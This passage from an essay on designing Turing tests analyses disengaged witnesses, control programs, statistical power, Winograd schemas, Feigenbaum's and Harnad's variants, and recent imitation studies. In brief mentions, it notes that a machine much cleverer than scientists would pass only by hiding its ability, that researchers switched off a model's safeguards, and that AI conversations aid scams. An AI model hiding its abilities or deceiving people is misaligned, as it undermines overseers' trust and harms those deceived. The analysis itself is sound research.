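Suppose each word a machine writes has a 1 in 50 chance of being a revealing mistake. If the human answers five questions in 10 words each and the machine has to match that length, it writes 50 words and has a 36 per cent chance of making no revealing mistakes. If the human writes 40 words per answer, the machine has to write 200, and that chance falls to 2 per cent.

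We don't know how often this happened in Finland. In the exchange about the ten-year-old selves, both answers are more than 30 words long in English translation, so that witness was not holding back. Segersven and Henttonen have published their quantitative data, so a good first check would be whether judges did worse in rounds with short answers.

A better way to remove the clue is to give both witnesses the same range, for example 20 to 60 words for an open question. The judge could then infer little from length, and neither witness could answer just "idk". The machine would also lose an unfair advantage, since it currently receives information about the human's answer that the human never gets about the machine's.

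### Judges with practice

The remedy for readout failure is to use skilled judges. In the Finnish test, judges did best when they looked for known strengths and weaknesses of language models, but they did this in only 24 rounds, which is too few to be sure that the approach works better.

Choosing judges who say they know about AI probably isn't enough. Hager and colleagues note that in Jones and Bergen's experiment, neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots was consistently related to accuracy. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists from the games with the machine because Turing wanted non-expert judges. Their judges were almost always right.

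Practice with feedback, which Jones and Bergen's judges did not get, looks more promising. The practice games should use current models, or judges will learn to spot the mistakes of older ones. Results from trained judges don't show how a machine would fare with ordinary people, so it makes sense to use both trained and untrained judges and report their results separately.

### Controls that ought to lose

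None of these rules guarantees engagement, so organisers also need a way to detect when it is missing. One way is to include a weak chatbot that attentive judges should easily identify. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, and their judges mistook it for a human in only 23 per cent of its games, so the judges were not all guessing.

Judges could still have guessed a lot. Suppose they always identify ELIZA when they make a real decision and toss a coin in the remaining games. ELIZA would win half of the coin tosses, so a win rate of 23 per cent would mean that judges guessed in 46 per cent of its games. In the fifteen-minute test, ELIZA won 17 per cent of its games, which would mean that judges guessed in 34 per cent of them.

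ELIZA also answers every message, so its score doesn't measure how judges treat a witness who stays silent. Testing a silent program would measure this directly. The program should lose every game against a person who writes. If the person is silent too, the judge has to guess, and the program should win about half the time. Suppose 4 per cent of the human witnesses stay silent and the program wins 8 per cent of its games. Guesses between two silent witnesses account for only 2 of those 8 percentage points. The other 6 must come from judges who ignored the program's silence or blamed the equipment for it.

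To measure how much low effort by the human witnesses helps the machine, the organisers could privately tell a random half of them to make little effort and the other half to help the judge as much as they can. The same machine would then play against both groups. If it won 35 per cent of its games against the people who tried and 60 per cent against those who didn't, low effort would have raised its win rate by 25 percentage points. If a fifth of the witnesses in an ordinary test made equally little effort, they would add about 5 points to the machine's win rate.

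People told to be lazy may not behave exactly like bored people, so this would be an estimate. These controls also take up games that the organisers could have used to test the machine. But without them, a win rate of 50 per cent could mean either that the machine is very good or that nobody was trying.

### How many games a disengaged test needs

Playing more games can make up for disengagement, but the price rises steeply. Suppose two machines win shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of their engaged games, and each wins half of its disengaged ones. If a share *e* of games are engaged, the difference between their overall win rates is:

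*e* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

The random error in a win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many games. If only a fraction *e* of games are engaged, the number of games needed grows roughly as 1/*e*². When only a fifth are engaged, the test needs about 25 times as many games as it would if all were.

The table gives approximate numbers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual 5 per cent standard.

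| Share of games that are engaged | 1/*e*² | Games per machine if engaged win rates are 50% and 30% | Games per machine if they are 50% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 90 | 12 |
| Half | 4 | 385 | 70 |
| A fifth | 25 | 2,450 | 480 |

The last column rises by more than 1/*e*² because win rates near 50 per cent vary more from sample to sample than a rate near 5 per cent. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games across all their machines, a large experiment for this field. If participants engaged in only a fifth of games, telling a 50 per cent machine from a 30 per cent one would take nearly five times as many.

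If raters can reliably identify the engaged games, the organisers need only enough games to collect 90 engaged ones for each machine. When a fifth of games are engaged, that means 450 games per machine instead of the 2,450 needed without sorting. The raters must not know the verdicts. They should also rate engagement only from the messages of the judge and the human witness, because a machine could otherwise get a game it was losing excluded by going quiet.

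### A protocol for an engaged Turing test

The protocol below is based on the analysis above. Nobody has yet tried it as a whole, and the exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

1. Use a three-party test in which the judge has to say which witness is the human. Ask for her confidence separately.
2. Tell the human witness that the job is to help the judge, and check before the game that both of them understand their roles.
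3. Pay everyone a fixed fee, with a bonus for the judge and the human witness if the verdict is right.
4. Start with a shared task, such as planning a rescue, which the judge works on separately with each witness so that neither can copy the other. After that, let her ask anything.
5. Allow 25 minutes. Accept a verdict only after the judge has asked each witness at least five questions, including one that follows up an earlier answer and one that tests knowledge or reasoning.
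6. Give both witnesses the same range of lengths for open questions, and don't tell the machine how much the human wrote.
7. Let half of the judges practise on ten games against current models, with feedback after each one.
8. Include ELIZA, a silent program and a simple program that uses the same style as the machine's persona. Ask a random group of human witnesses to make little effort, and analyse their games separately.
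9. If a witness goes silent, check the equipment. Replay the game if something has failed, and let the verdict stand if nothing has.
10. Run about 50 pilot games to estimate the share that are engaged, then use it to fix the number of games in advance.

A published result should include:

- the instructions to the participants and the machine's full prompt, with a note of who wrote it
- the number of games the organisers dropped, with the reason and the machine involved
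- the win rate of every machine and control, with its margin of error
- the number of words each witness wrote, and the share of human witnesses who made little effort in the view of raters who hadn't seen the verdicts
- how often judges followed up an answer or tested knowledge or reasoning
- the machine's win rate in games where the judge and the human witness both engaged, next to its win rate in all games
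- the transcripts, without names, so that other researchers can rate the engagement for themselves

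## Tests in which silence or evasion scores nothing

Better rules can get more evidence from a conversation, but the computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted to replace the conversation because he thought it rewarded evasion. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complain that the Loebner Prize transcripts contain puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, everything "except clear and direct answers to questions". The judge can only keep asking, and five minutes is too short to get past the canned jokes.

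In Scientific American, Gary Marcus quotes an exchange in which someone asked Eugene Goostman how many legs an ant has and told it to answer straightforwardly. It replied "Something between 2 and 4", suggested three, and remarked on how fruitful the conversation was. The judge in a Turing test has to consider whether a 13-year-old boy might write that, but in a biology quiz the answer is wrong because ants have six legs.

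Levesque and colleagues also object that the Turing test depends on deception. A machine has to invent an answer to "How tall are you?", and they would prefer a test that lets it show that it thinks without pretending to be somebody.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque's alternative is a reading test made of Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two but in which the pronoun refers to different things. He named them after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used a sentence of this kind in 1972. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The test taker must say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the right answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

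People get both versions right because they know that an object must be smaller than a container to fit inside it. A program that always picks the first noun gets one version right and the other wrong. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so any rule that ignores the changed word will be right only half the time on average.

The changed word must not give the answer away by itself. Levesque and colleagues reject a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. They also reject one about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast. The word "fast" is associated with racecars, so they replace the racecar with a delivery truck.

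A joke or a change of subject earns no credit because the marker only compares each answer with a key. The marker doesn't consider what sort of person might have given the answer, so a persona cannot excuse a wrong one. Levesque and colleagues suggest a test of 50 questions, which would take a person about 25 minutes. A silent program would score 0. A program that tossed a coin would average 25 and have about a one in 475 million chance of reaching 45.

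Unlike in a Turing test, the machine also gains nothing when people are bored, because its score depends only on its own answers. The organisers need people only to check that the questions are easy and to set the pass mark.

### How language models overtook the schemas

The test had one public contest, in 2016. Six programs answered 60 pronoun questions from books and other published texts, and the best got 58 per cent right. On the main collection of schemas, where people score about 95 per cent, progress was sudden:

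| Date | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57.1% | *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | Kocijan and colleagues |

The programs that did best were language models with extra training on similar questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2011 the researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could probably solve the problem. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, built the first program that did much better than chance.

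These programs answered every question directly and usually correctly, but Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the test, concluded that it had failed to measure common sense. Some of the questions could be answered without it. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can answer correctly just because people often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. Other researchers found that 37 of 273 sentences had this weakness. When another group corrected for such clues and for flaws in the training and scoring, the models' performance dropped significantly.

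The test's designers had also assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people seem to use it. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that he expected engineers to find clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language.

A high score was supposed to be far more likely from a program with common sense than from one without it. Once programs could score 90 per cent by other means, this likelihood ratio fell towards 1, even though no program had evaded a question. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares this with the Turing test, which programs can also exploit without human-level intelligence. Kocijan and colleagues were writing about the language models of their time. Results on harder and more varied tasks show that today's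 models can do far more.

Several researchers had suggested asking programs to explain their answers. The designers decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations. Marcus's proposal, a program that can watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, has the same difficulty. If a person has to judge the explanations, a fluent but empty one may earn marks.

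### Specialists who question a colleague

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that solve problems in specialist fields, proposed a version of the Turing test in which the judge asks about a scientific field. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003), he specifies that the judge and the human witness are both members of the US National Academies and work in the same field, such as astrophysics or molecular biology. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as she might with a colleague. The organisers run the test in three fields, and the machine succeeds if the judge in at least one of them does not reliably tell it from the scientist.

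Feigenbaum's test removes most of the reward for evasion. An astrophysicist who answered "idk" to a question about astrophysics would seem very odd, and neither youth nor shyness would explain it. Slang is also less useful, because Feigenbaum lets the organisers restrict the conversation to the technical language of the field. But the test still relies on the judge to set hard problems and on the scientist to work on them carefully.

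The pass mark also makes repetition essential. If each of the three judges has an 80 per cent chance of being right and plays only once, at least one will be wrong in 49 per cent of tests, and the machine will pass even though every judge is good at spotting it. Feigenbaum suggests playing several games in each field with different pairs of scientists, which would largely solve this problem.

He also noticed that a machine much cleverer than the scientists would be easy to identify, because it would produce sound theories that no human had thought of. It would therefore fail the test unless it hid its ability.

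### A robot that has to live among people

Harnad widened the Turing test to cover everything people can do. In his Total Turing Test, the machine is a robot that has to recognise, handle and describe real objects and deal with real people, and its behaviour must be indistinguishable from a person's. He argues that typed words alone test too little. Someone who tried to learn a language only from a dictionary would keep looking up words without learning what they mean, because each definition leads to more words. Some words have to connect with things the speaker has seen or touched.

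Harnad thinks this version also escapes Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle could follow rules for Chinese symbols without understanding them. But to do everything a seeing robot does, he would have to look at the objects himself, and then he would be seeing them.

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, adds that even the typed version should last a lifetime and that no machine could pass it in an evening. A long test makes idleness much easier to detect. A robot that sits in a chair and ignores everyone might seem human for an afternoon. Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of ignoring a stranger's questions on any given day, independently of other days. Only about 0.6 per cent of people would stay silent for ten days in a row, so a robot that did so would stand out. People could also ask it to do practical tasks, such as putting the milk in the fridge, and see whether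 it had done them, whatever excuse it gave.

This test does more than the other alternatives to open chat to stop a machine from passing with a narrow routine. Harnad calls models of single abilities "toys", because there are always more ways to produce a fragment of human behaviour than to produce all of it. The Winograd schemas support his point, since language models could choose the right noun by a method the designers had not foreseen.

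But a lifelong test is no use for comparing two models this year. *Peeking behind the screen* argues, as French did, that only something that had lived a human life could pass even the typed test under rigorous questioning, and concludes that the test is too hard to be a useful measure. It compares this to testing strength with a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who passed would be strong, but nobody would pass, so the test could not distinguish a weightlifter from a child.

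### Six tasks and 72,191 judgements

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, describes a much more practical set of tests. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, and 1,916 other people judged the answers in 72,191 tests. A 2025 preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans*, gives the methods and results in detail.

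In the three language tasks, people and models wrote captions for pictures, responded to a word with the first word that came to mind, and held conversations. In the three vision tasks, they named the main colour in a picture, listed three things they saw in it, and moved their eyes across it (the models generated a sequence of points to look at). A judge saw one answer or conversation at a time and decided whether it came from a human or a machine.

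The rules made it hard to avoid the task. In the captioning task, the website warned people who wrote fewer than six words, answered within four seconds or submitted the same caption twice in a row. This ruled out lazy answers like "idk", which would have made it harder to tell the people from the machines.

| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
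| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Guessing would give an average of 50 per cent, so the judges could barely tell the two apart on any task. Simple statistical classifiers did better on most tasks. On captions, for example, a classifier recognised 72 per cent of the human answers and 83 per cent of the machine ones without seeing the pictures. But it had learned from thousands of labelled captions, and when given only as many examples as people received in a training session, it did worse than they did. The training improved people's accuracy only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. Brief practice games may therefore help the judges in a Turing test less than one would hope.

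A set task forces a witness to produce a response, but the response need not depend on the question. As a check, Zhang and colleagues laid the same eye movements over different pictures, and judges were right only 50 per cent of the time. A program that ignored the picture could have gone undetected, because people don't know what normal eye movements look like. But judges were right 82 per cent of the time when the eyes stayed fixed on one random point.

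The scores also measure how much an answer resembles a human one, not how good it is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dog that is hard to see in a picture. If people and a machine both take it for a wolf, the machine has imitated them well but is wrong. In the captioning task, the model GIT wrote more accurate captions than BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. In general, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it imitated people. Judges took an older chatbot, Blenderbot, for human in 67 per cent of conversations between machines, but recognised only 64 per cent of conversations between two people as human.

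### A proof that a computer can check

Giving a machine a problem and checking its solution is a simpler way to find out what it can do. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

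The problem concerns two ways to combine the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns, each combines more than two billion billion products, some of which are subtracted in the determinant. A short cut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable short cut that uses only additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must eventually exceed any fixed power of the grid's size as the grid grows.

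Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms of mathematics and earlier steps. It accepts a correct proof whether the writing seems human or not, and it rejects a blank file or a joke. Mathematicians still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but they don't have to form an impression of the prover. The models also could not have copied the answer from their training data, as they may have done with some Winograd schemas, because nobody had found a proof before.

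The same ability would be a handicap in a Turing test. A witness that proved VP ≠ VNP on request would reveal itself as a machine, but a witness playing the introverted 19-year-old could write "no idea lol" and seem human.

A proof is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but failing to produce one, like failing the Turing test, is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. A proof also doesn't show how well the model would do outside mathematics.

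### What a fixed task leaves out

A Winograd schema test shows which noun the machine chose, but not why. In conversation, the judge could ask whether the trophy would fit if the suitcase were made of rubber, then ask about the answer, as Turing's judge did with the sonnet. After their own test failed, Kocijan and colleagues mention interactive questioning as one way to find out how deeply a system understands.

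Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test in which judges could ask anything. The machine was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the judges were right every time, although judges who only read finished conversations had done little better than chance. Asking their own questions probably helped the judges, but the model also refused some questions by saying that it was an AI, and the length and timing of its replies may have revealed it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with LLaMA-3-70B and switched off its safeguards, judges made mistakes but became more accurate as the conversation went on.

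Fixed tests also leave little room for surprise. Davis could write only about three schemas an hour, the main collection never reached 300 sentences, and just one schema deals with what people know about each other's beliefs. A judge can raise that subject, or any other, at any time. The machine can also give answers that no marker would have thought to put in a key, as Turing's witness did when it objected that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

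Levesque was glad to be rid of deception, but sometimes people need to know how well a machine can deceive. Zhang and colleagues note that criminals already use AI-generated conversations to make their scams more convincing. A bank can't learn from a model's score on pronouns or its proofs in Lean whether the model could persuade a customer for ten minutes that it was her grandson. To find out, someone has to let the model try it in conversation with people who can question it.
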